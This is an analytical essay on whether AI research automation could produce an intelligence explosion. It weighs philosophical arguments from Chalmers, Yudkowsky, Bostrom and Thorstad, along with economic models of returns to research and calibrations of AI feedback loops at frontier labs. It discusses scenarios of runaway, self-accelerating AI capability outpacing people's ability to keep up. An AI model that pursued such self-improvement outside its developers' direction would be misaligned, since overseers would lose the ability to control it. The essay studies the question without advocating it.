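If training compute stops growing, gains of this kind stop growing too. Davidson illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains one model with $10^{25}$ operations in 2025 and another with $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. The old methods would have needed $10^{26}$ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new methods are 3.3 times as efficient at that scale. At the 2025 scale, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient, and that is the relevant figure if compute is fixed. Davidson thinks the correction is probably small, because companies measure their progress every few months and their training runs don't grow much in between. Companies could settle the question by publishing the gain at both scales.

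### Better data, or better algorithms?

AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress* (2025) that networks have changed rather little in recent years and that most improvement has come from better training data. Developers filter text more carefully and have models write material that teaches particular skills.

Millidge's claim can be reconciled with Gundlach and colleagues. The transformer dates from 2017, so it could explain most of the progress over a decade but little of the progress since its introduction. Millidge's claim would also help explain why progress looks faster on benchmarks than in loss. Training on text full of worked solutions may make a model much better at solving problems without making it much better at predicting ordinary web pages. The formula leaves out this effect because $D$ is only the number of tokens, whatever their content.

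If Millidge is right, some of the measured efficiency gain comes from uncounted compute. When a strong model writes the training data for the next one, the measurement includes the compute for the final training run but not the compute used to write the data.

Kaplan wrote in December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. The compute figures make this believable. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took around $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so a Claude model trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations used less than five times as much compute. By the corrected formula, a fivefold increase lowers the reducible loss by only a quarter, which is hardly enough to explain the difference between GPT-4 and the Claude models of 2026.

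IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, another author of the 2020 paper, thinks progress could keep accelerating as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger. But both men also say that compute remains very important. The compute figure for a final run also excludes the experiments that produced the training recipe. Better algorithms could therefore account for most of the gains and still have depended on a fast-growing stock of chips.

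### What the laws contribute to a claim of rapid progress

Scaling laws can turn a claim about research speed into a claim about loss. Halving the reducible loss on fixed training compute takes about a 49-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, if a better recipe acts like extra compute. The table shows how long that would take at each of the three estimated rates, and how long if automation made the same research ten times as fast:

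| Yearly gain in efficiency | At the present speed | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.5 years | 4.2 months |
| 6-fold | 2.2 years | 2.6 months |
| 10-fold | 1.7 years | 2.0 months |

The tenfold speedup is an assumption that scaling laws can't justify. The laws also don't show what a model with half the reducible loss could do, so they are a poor argument against rapid progress too. Returns to compute diminish steeply within one training recipe, but researchers have repeatedly found better recipes, and a modest fall in loss has sometimes come with a large gain in ability.

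Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. He notes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but also that researchers have missed simple insights for years. AI agents already do well on tasks with a clear score that takes little compute to measure, and loss on small models is that kind of score. But methods like the transformer show the least advantage in small models. An agent that kept whatever worked best in small runs could discard the most important ideas, unless it also had the compute to test how their benefits grew with scale.

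## Does more intelligence make it easier to build more intelligence?

I. J. Good argued that machines designing better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion, but he left out the premise that more intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. Scaling laws can't establish this premise, because they relate a model's performance to its size and training data rather than to the ability of its designer. Later philosophers and AI theorists have looked for support in general arguments, human evolution and the history of research.

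### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then goes:

1. There will be AI before long. Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too, if necessary by simulating a brain.
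2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after. Developers will probably have built the AI by a method they can improve, such as machine learning, and a better method will yield a more intelligent system.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. Each system can create one that is more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed margin, and enough of these steps add up to AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

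"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. The third premise is the one that depends on the proportionality thesis.

Chalmers's argument requires the thesis to hold only until AI++ is reached. If AI++ requires a hundredfold increase in intelligence, 49 generations of 10% gains are enough. The argument also works without a single quantity called intelligence, as long as some ability, such as programming, improves itself and the abilities people care about improve along with it. If the desired gain in scientific ability took a thousandfold gain in programming, it would take 73 generations at the same rate.

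This version avoids the problem of defining intelligence, but it depends heavily on how closely different abilities are linked. AI agents are much better at raising a score than at choosing what to work on. They could keep improving as programmers without becoming good at directing research.

Chalmers lists other obstacles besides a ceiling on intelligence and diminishing returns. People might be unable to start the process, or the self-improving ability might have little connection with other abilities. He also describes "defeaters", which prevent systems from using abilities they have. These include disasters and shortages of energy or money, but he thinks the most likely defeaters are motives. People or machines may not want to build the next system, or may stop others from building it.

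Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a lack of ability. This makes his conclusion weaker than it looks, because it only holds if there are no defeaters. His argument could still be sound even if a shortage of chips stopped every attempt at an intelligence explosion.

### The evidence for proportional returns

Chalmers gives only brief direct evidence for the thesis. He says that small differences in design ability among people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing, a pioneer of computing, could design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

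Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two good objections to the Turing example. First, Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so the example can't show that returns stay high. Second, intelligence is different from design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. Thorstad adds that design ability is what would have to grow, and Turing's machines may have had none.

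The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers's argument on the grounds that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers pointed out that his definitions require every step to be at least as big as the first. That is logically fair, but it doesn't show that anyone could keep taking steps of that size. Chalmers accepted that his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

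The same reply includes a parody that a teacher suggested to him. Suppose we train a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this, because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. AI may well be different, since developers can copy and edit software and aren't limited to the capacity of a human brain. But the case for an explosion then depends on those facts about AI as well as Good's reasoning.

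### What a small difference in returns does

Take again a machine that scores 100 and designs a successor that is 10% better. The table shows three ways the series could continue:

| Gains after the first 10% | Score after 3 generations | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 133 | 259 | 11,739 |
| 5% every time | 121 | 171 | 1,201 |
| Half the previous gain | 118 | 121 | 121 |

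The first two series grow exponentially, though the second grows much more slowly. The third converges. Gains can also shrink without the score ever reaching a ceiling. If the $n$th gain is 10% divided by $n$ (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the score eventually passes any number, but it takes about 620 generations to double. So we need to know how quickly returns diminish, not just that they do.

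After three generations, the second and third series are only three points apart. An ordinary benchmark might not distinguish them, although by the fiftieth generation one has improved twelvefold and the other has almost stopped improving. Even a careful record of the first few AI systems built by AI could therefore leave the main question unanswered.

### Does human evolution show that returns are high?

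Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the quantity in question "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI uses its thinking to get better algorithms or more computing power, which give it more thinking to invest. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on $k$, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. A reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1, but at 1.0006, the level the reactor reached, it doubled every two minutes.

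Yudkowsky thinks $k$ for AI could be far above 1, and much of his evidence comes from human evolution. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder than the last, progress should have slowed, but the fossil record shows brain size growing at a steady or slightly increasing rate. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had soon stopped being useful, brains should have shrunk to save energy as they became more efficient, but they grew.

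Natural selection improved intelligence very inefficiently. By Yudkowsky's calculation, a gene that gives a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. Engineers can plan ahead and change many things at once, so he expects them to make the same improvements more easily.

The fossil record is decent evidence that there was no steep barrier between ape and human intelligence. How hard the individual steps were is less clear, because natural selection may have come to favor intelligence much more strongly, which could hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky thinks selection had little room to strengthen, since a mutation with too small an advantage rarely spreads at all. He concedes that sexual selection could have rewarded small gains in intelligence out of proportion to their usefulness.

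A bigger problem is that natural selection designed the brains, not earlier brains, and it didn't get better at designing them as they improved. Yudkowsky argues that if a constant designer made steady progress, a designer that improves with each step should make faster and faster progress. That follows only if a more intelligent brain is also better at designing brains, which is the point at issue.

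Returns may also be quite different for machines. If the training recipe stays the same, halving a language model's reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. Yudkowsky would reply that most of the gains will come from better algorithms, but we can't learn from the fossil record how hard those are to find.

He predicts that a self-improving AI without outside help will either get stuck or start improving very rapidly, with few cases in between. METR's agents, which made the NanoGPT code slightly faster and then found no further improvements, fit the first possibility. Progress at AI companies doesn't test the prediction, because their researchers keep providing outside help.

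### Can anyone measure Bostrom's two terms?

Bostrom puts the question into an equation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

As Thorstad explains, optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of optimization power needed for one more unit of intelligence. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, notes that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance.

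These definitions make the equation true automatically, just as average speed is by definition distance divided by time. Suppose a laboratory with 100 researchers improves its AI by 10 points a year, then hires 100 more and still gets 10 points a year. Either recalcitrance has doubled or the new researchers contribute nothing. To find out which, the laboratory would need to judge the quality of their work, and the obvious way to do that is by the results it is trying to explain.

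The laboratory could instead measure effort by counting hours and chips. That measure would be independent of the outcome, but any change in the quality of the effort would show up as a change in recalcitrance. Recalcitrance can only be calculated afterwards, from the progress the effort produced, so past values are useful for forecasting only if there is some reason to expect the pattern to continue.

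The equation is still useful for showing how much depends on that pattern. According to Thorstad, intelligence in Bostrom's model doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. The following equation reproduces those figures, with time in months and intelligence $I$ starting at 1:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\ln 2}{18}\cdot\frac{1+I}{R}$$

In the numerator, 1 is the effort of everyone else and $I$ is the AI's own effort. To get infinity at 18 months, recalcitrance $R$ has to fall as intelligence rises, so that $R = 1/I$. The table compares this with constant and rising recalcitrance. All three versions start at the same speed:

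| Recalcitrance | Intelligence after 18 months | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls ($R = 1/I$) | Infinite | – | – |
| Stays the same ($R = 1$) | 3 | 7 | 202 |
| Rises ($R = I$) | 2.1 | 3.1 | 7.0 |

Benthall analyzes the second and third cases more generally. He finds that intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, but approaches linear growth if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. He says Bostrom doesn't mention that recalcitrance might rise. That seems a little unfair, since Thorstad notes that Bostrom expects improvements to simulated brains to have diminishing returns.

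Bostrom does give reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For example, once engineers had simulated one brain, they could quickly simplify the simulation, and an AI that had learned from a small database could then read the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds these scenarios plausible but thinks Bostrom infers too much from them. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, made a similar objection about spare hardware and unread text, which an AI can use only once. These gains could matter a great deal if they came at a dangerous moment, but they aren't a continuing source of growth.

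### One machine or a whole economy?

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson regards intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks, which takes many separate tools. In his view, improving any single part would not make the whole system much better. Progress therefore comes from many small innovations made across the economy, and he thinks no single project is likely to get far ahead.

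Hanson, like Yudkowsky, expects fast growth. In a 2008 article that Cunningham quotes, he suggested that the world economy's doubling time could fall from about 15 years to between a week and a month. They disagree mostly about where the growth would happen.

Yudkowsky replies that this depends on how easily improvements spread. Importing knowledge from richer countries helps poorer ones catch up, but chimpanzees couldn't import human genes, so our ancestors kept pulling ahead. An AI project would be more like our ancestors if it kept its methods secret, had few rivals and used a design so unusual that others couldn't adopt its improvements.

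AI research has examples of both kinds of progress. In the NanoGPT contest, programmers cut training time by more than half through many small changes, as Hanson would expect. The transformer, by contrast, was a single change that accounts for much of a decade's gain in efficiency at large scale, but researchers published it and the whole industry benefited. Returns could therefore be high for AI research as a whole without being high for any one laboratory, let alone one machine.

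Hanson also argued that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter, because human intelligence was growing anyway. IQ scores, for example, have been rising by about three points a decade. Chalmers answered that this would add only 90 points in three centuries, far less than the difference between a mouse and a person. He also saw little reason to expect economic and cultural growth to make up the difference in that time.

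### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet made a more basic objection in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so a better brain alone doesn't make a proportionally better problem-solver. A brilliant mathematician born 20,000 years ago, for instance, would have had no numerals.

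Chalmers had responded to a similar objection in his 2012 reply. He wrote that if a body and a culture are essential, developers can give an AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate its whole environment. He accepted that this might take more resources. The training text of current language models already contains a good deal of human culture.

This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is impossible, but it does less to show that progress would be fast. An AI that has read everything people have written about training models still has to run experiments to learn something new, so how fast it improves depends partly on how long those experiments take.

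Benthall reaches a similar conclusion by treating intelligence as the ability to predict. A program can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately, running faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. Once its calculations are exact, they can't get more accurate, and its hardware limits its speed. He argues that a program can't intelligently choose better starting assumptions without evidence. Further improvement therefore depends on better hardware and data, which have to come from outside the program.

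The existence of a limit doesn't show that anyone is close to it. The compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, so the methods of 2019 clearly left plenty of room for improvement. Benthall's point about starting assumptions is also too strict for AI research. A network's design is a kind of starting assumption, and researchers improve it by testing different designs on data they already have.

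### Do good ideas run out?

Thorstad's main objection is that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. He compares this to fishing in a pond where the remaining fish live deeper and are harder to fool. More intelligent researchers would still face this difficulty because it comes from the problems that remain.

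But computer chips kept improving during that period because companies put vastly more effort into the research. In an intelligence explosion, better AI would supply the extra effort. Ord shows that even a standard economic model in which ideas get harder to find can produce explosive growth, because more efficient AI provides more research labor on the same chips. Growth is explosive only if that labor increases fast enough to make up for the harder problems. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns, but he expects even a small decline in returns to become large over many rounds of self-improvement.

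He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in compute has produced only linear growth in Elo ratings. But a linear rise in Elo means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the evidence from these games depends on choosing Elo points as the measure of ability.

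Thorstad anticipates complaints about his choice of measures and invites his opponents to find better ones that grow exponentially. METR's time horizon, published the following year, has grown exponentially, but it doesn't settle the matter because its growth also looks linear on another reasonable scale.

His remaining argument is that the singularity hypothesis is extraordinary, so people who believe it need to provide extraordinary evidence. He attacks a very strong version, in which growth accelerates until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He seems right that nobody has provided enough evidence for this version.

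But the same demand doesn't apply to every claim of rapid progress. Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Making five years of ordinary progress in one year would require far less than the singularity hypothesis as Thorstad defines it, and people might still have great trouble keeping up. Anyone who argues that returns will fall before that point is also making a prediction and should have evidence for it.

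The proportionality thesis is about how much greater intelligence improves the ability to build more intelligence, and none of this evidence measures that. The fossil record concerns natural selection's returns on improving brains, and the figures for drugs and chips concern human researchers in other fields. This evidence makes it plausible that returns could stay high for a while, but doubtful that they would stay high through many orders of magnitude of improvement. To find out how long they would last, researchers would have to measure how much AI research improves AI and how much that improvement adds to further research.

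## When does the feedback loop speed itself up?

Economists have worked on a similar problem for decades, because economic growth also depends on research, and research seems to get harder as technology advances. Their models relate the amount of research to the rate at which technology improves, without including intelligence. Anyone with data on both can try to estimate how strongly the amount of research affects the rate of improvement.

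### Why research effort has to keep growing

The standard equation comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. For AI it becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $R$ is research effort and $\theta$ is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. Doubling research effort multiplies this growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$, and $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Doubling efficiency with the same effort divides the growth rate by $2^{\beta}$, because the easier improvements are gone.

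Efficiency can therefore grow steadily only if effort grows fast enough to cancel the rising difficulty. The two effects cancel when

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of effort}}$$

and economists call $r$ the return to research. If $r$ is 0.5, a laboratory that increases its effort by 10% a year gets efficiency growth of about 5% a year.

In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two other economists applied this to American productivity, the amount the economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 0.27, and their own method gives about 0.32. At those returns, doubling productivity takes roughly ten times the research effort.

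Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalyzed these data and found no statistically significant effect of research effort on productivity (p = 0.13). Both series rise so smoothly together that 66 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations. There may be other good reasons to believe that researchers raise productivity, but the figure of 0.32 depends on assuming that they do.

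### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the models become twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research effort is then compute multiplied by efficiency, or $R = KA$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta K^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Higher efficiency now adds researchers as well as making the remaining problems harder. The growth rate rises with efficiency if $\lambda > \beta$, which means $r > 1$. The amount of compute, $K$, affects how fast efficiency grows but not whether that growth accelerates.

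A similar argument applies to the whole economy. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that standard models of research-driven growth generally predict explosive growth once investment can increase the supply of labor. AI could make this possible because companies could use their profits to create more workers, which they can't do when all workers are human. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out conditions for this kind of growth in 2017.

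Eth and Davidson use an equivalent definition of $r$: the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. If research divides perfectly among workers ($\lambda = 1$), each doubling of software takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. With $r = 0.7$ and a first doubling in 30 days, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but software still improves 32-fold in 300 days. A return below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration in this model, but it doesn't rule out large improvements within a year.

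With $r = 3$, each doubling takes only 63% as long as the last. If researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so that doubling their number raises the speed of progress by just 41% ($\lambda = 0.5$), each doubling takes 79% as long as the last. Progress still accelerates, but more gradually.

### What is the return to research on software?

Erdil and colleagues estimated $r$ for five kinds of software:

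| Field | Data on efficiency | Return to research | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 255 measurements | 0.83 | About 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | Doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
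| Linear programming, an optimization method | Doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The chess estimate has by far the best data. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests the developers completed each day, and here they did find evidence that more effort brought faster progress (p = 0.004). For each of the other four fields, they had one average rate of improvement and a count of people publishing papers on the subject. They combined these with a very loose starting assumption centered on a return of 1, but one observation per field isn't enough to test whether the equation itself is right.

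The chess example also shows that simply dividing growth rates can be misleading. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, which gives a return of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full data. Dividing the rates works well only when both quantities have been growing steadily.

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision because its methods are closest to those of frontier AI. They also cite a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI, which suggested a return at least as high for language models. For algorithms in general, they compare a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. That gives a return of 4, which they treat with great caution. They conclude that the return is probably above 1.

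These estimates count only people, but vision researchers also had more and more chips to experiment with. The vision figures imply that the number of researchers grew by about 90% a year. If experimental compute grew fourfold a year and accounted for half of research effort, the return would be about 0.9 instead of 1.4. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out compute could distort their estimates, but they don't calculate by how much.

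The estimate also measures the efficiency of training, whereas the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the efficiency of running them. This difference may matter less. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI analysis of image recognition in which training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency doubled every 15.

### Several loops at once

AI depends on other technologies besides software, and progress in one can help another. Efficiency grows at an increasing rate only if a 1% rise in its level produces more than 1% more improvement per year. Suppose a 1% improvement in software yields 0.7% more progress in software and 0.4% more in chip design, while a 1% improvement in chips yields 0.7% more progress in chip design and 0.4% more in software. Neither field can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7% is below the 1% threshold. But if both improve by 1%,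 each then progresses 1.1% faster, which is enough to sustain one.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes networks of this kind and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other fields produces a singularity within six years.

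That is surprisingly little automation outside software, but the result comes from a simple model fitted to recent trends, and real output can't become infinite. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change the outcome if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, so the outcome depends heavily on how fast it would spread.

The economic loop has already started in individual companies, where better models bring in revenue that buys chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could in principle produce an acceleration without any improvement in algorithms. This claim differs from the one about a fixed stock of chips, because the growing stock of chips is part of the loop. They leave the economic loop out of their calibration because estimating it would require five more elasticities, including how much output rises with AI capability. They also expect it to be slower.

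### A condition for partly automated research

The simple model assumes that AI has already replaced every researcher. Cunningham and colleagues instead follow an improvement around the loop as it exists now, with people still in it. Three quantities matter:

- $r$, the return to research
- $e$, the percentage rise in research effort when AI capability rises by 1%
- $c$, the percentage rise in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%

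A 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by $c$%, which raises research effort by $ec$%. The extra effort increases the growth rate of efficiency by $\lambda ec$%, while the greater difficulty of the remaining problems reduces it by $\beta$%. The growth rate therefore rises if $\lambda ec$ is greater than $\beta$, or

$$r \times e \times c > 1.$$

When research is fully automated in the simple model, a 1% gain in efficiency means 1% more research labor, so $ec = 1$ and the condition is again $r > 1$.

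Cunningham and colleagues tried putting numbers into this. They took efficiency to be tripling each year, and research effort as well, since both the number of researchers and the supply of chips had been growing at about that rate. That makes $r = 1$. For $c$ they used the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on the assumption that better algorithms act like extra compute. Capability, in their units, is the exponential of the ECI score, and $c$ comes out at about 6.5. The condition is then

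$$1 \times 6.5 \times e > 1,$$

so $e$ has to exceed 0.15. In other words, each additional ECI point has to increase research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if changing from one to the other made its research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured $e$, but the survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift gives a rough idea. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is

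$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087,$$

or about 9% a point, well short of 15%. (The staff were describing Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, so the comparison is loose.)

To see what this means, imagine that algorithmic efficiency triples:

1. The ECI rises by $6.5 \times \ln 3$, or about 7.1 points.
2. At 8.7% a point, research effort rises by a factor of $\exp(7.1 \times 0.087)$, or about 1.9.
3. With $r = 1$, keeping the same growth rate after efficiency triples would take three times the effort.
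4. Effort has not even doubled, so efficiency grows more slowly than before.

If progress is proportional to effort, the growth rate falls to about 62% of what it was. At exactly the threshold, effort would also have tripled and the growth rate would have stayed the same.

### A loop can be important without sustaining itself

Multiplying the three numbers gives a loop strength of $1 \times 0.087 \times 6.5$, or about 0.56. So a 1% improvement from outside the loop leads to a further 0.56%, which leads to another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. If a company kept adding people and chips at a steady rate, its algorithms would eventually improve 2.3 times as fast as they would with no feedback from AI.

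METR estimates that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast at Anthropic since October 2025. A loop strength of only about 0.47 would eventually produce a speedup of that size, so the acceleration doesn't prove that the loop has passed 1, even if AI caused all of it. The difference would appear if Anthropic stopped adding people and chips, because progress would then slow down if the loop strength were below 1 and keep speeding up if it were above 1.

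### How easily does the verdict change?

The calibration depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Estimates range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models, or 2.5-fold at frontier scale, to tenfold for all methods together. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold. Their paper doesn't work through the alternatives, but the calculation is simple. This table keeps $c$ at 6.5 and changes the growth of efficiency and effort:

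| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effort | Return to research | Required gain per ECI point | Loop strength at 8.7% a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 6-fold | 3-fold | 1.63 | 9.4% | 0.92 |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.10 | 7.3% | 1.18 |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 1.43 | 11% | 0.81 |

With tenfold growth in efficiency and the same growth in research effort as before, the threshold drops to about 7% and the loop speeds itself up. With sixfold growth in efficiency, it falls just short. But if research effort has been growing fivefold, even tenfold growth in efficiency isn't enough. Fivefold growth in effort is quite possible, given how quickly companies have been increasing the compute they use to run agents.

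The ECI offers a partial check. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. With $c = 6.5$, threefold growth in efficiency accounts for 7 of those points, and training compute would have to grow almost threefold a year to account for the rest. Sixfold growth accounts for nearly 12, so compute would have to grow by only about 40%. Tenfold growth accounts for 15, slightly more than the whole rise, so training compute couldn't have grown at all. Since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less training compute than outsiders had assumed, the sixfold estimate looks at least as plausible as the threefold one. This check assumes that $c$ didn't change when reinforcement learning arrived, which is doubtful.

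Spreading the uplift evenly over 16 points may also hide a recent change. If the first 8 points made staff only 10% more productive and the next 8 brought the total to fourfold, the recent gain would be about 16% a point, which is above the threshold even with $r = 1$. Cunningham and colleagues think $e$ has probably been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

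The value of $r$ could also be too high, because it comes from dividing two growth rates, and that method gave an answer three times too high for Stockfish. In a separate note, two METR researchers who worked on the paper describe the calibration as very loose.

### Faster staff and more research

All of these figures depend on the assumption that a fourfold uplift for staff is a fourfold increase in research effort, but effort also includes chips. A team whose members work four times as fast doesn't get four times as many GPUs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define research effort as a combination of human labor, experimental compute and inference compute.

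They weight each input by its share of spending, because a company trying to get the most research for its money will shift spending until an extra dollar buys the same amount of research from every input. If salaries are a third of the research budget, 1% more work from the staff adds about a third of 1% to total effort. A fourfold uplift then raises effort by a factor of $4^{1/3}$, or about 1.6. Over 16 points that is only 2.9% a point, and the loop strength is 0.19. Even if efficiency grew tenfold a year, the loop strength would be 0.39.

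This correction makes a bigger difference than any change in the table. But it uses a rough figure for salaries and assumes that each input's share stays constant, whereas a company with far more productive researchers might reorganize its experiments to suit them.

Another way to estimate $e$ starts from AI workers instead of human ones. Older research on trading training compute against inference compute implies that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of a model. To get $e$, Cunningham and colleagues multiply this benefit (0.15 to 0.3 in logarithms) by the share of research spending that goes to running AI. They found no data on that share. If it were 20%, each point would raise research effort by 3% to 6%. Reaching the 15% threshold would require a share of at least 51% at the higher estimate of the benefit, and at the lower estimate even 100%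 would fall just short. With a return to research of 2.1, a share of 24% to 49% would be enough, depending on the estimate. The feedback could therefore become much stronger as companies move their budgets from people and experiments to agents, even if the advances from one model to the next don't get bigger.

Greater efficiency also lets a company run more copies of the same model. An appendix to the paper treats this as a separate loop, which could raise the total above 1 when the main loop alone is below it. METR's NanoGPT experiment suggests this second loop is weak for now, since the agents stopped finding improvements after a few thousand dollars of work.

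A company could measure $e$ more directly by giving similar research teams different models and the same budget for experiments. Suppose the logarithm of a team's output has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two models were one ECI point apart, the company would need about 1,250 teams for each model to measure the gain per point with a standard error of 2 percentage points. If they were eight points apart, it would need about 20, but the result would average over several generations and could miss a recent rise.

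### Delays, other laboratories and research in parallel

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* arrives at nearly the same condition by a different route. It borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case. Here the number is

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is the potential gain in research productivity from better AI, $\chi$ is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment, and $\sigma$ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If capability means the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, then $\chi a$ equals $\lambda ec$ and $\sigma$ equals $\beta$, so $\mathcal{R}$ equals $r \times e \times c$.

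The model adds a delay, because a better AI can't help with research until somebody has trained, tested and released it. If $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.5 and a full round of the loop takes six months, a small early gain can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 every six months, however quickly the research itself goes. A loop with $\mathcal{R}$ just above 1 would also look much like ordinary progress at first.

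It also treats laboratories as a network. If three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6, and each gains another 0.25 from each of the other two through published papers, shared software and departing employees, the total for each is 1.1. The industry could then sustain an acceleration that no laboratory could sustain alone. Even a careful measurement inside one company might miss this.

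The reproduction number can fall again as a line of research runs out of improvements, and it can recover if somebody finds a new line. The paper's scenarios show the effects of different values, but it has no direct estimates of $a$, $\chi$ or $\sigma$, so it can't determine whether the industry's reproduction number is above or below 1.

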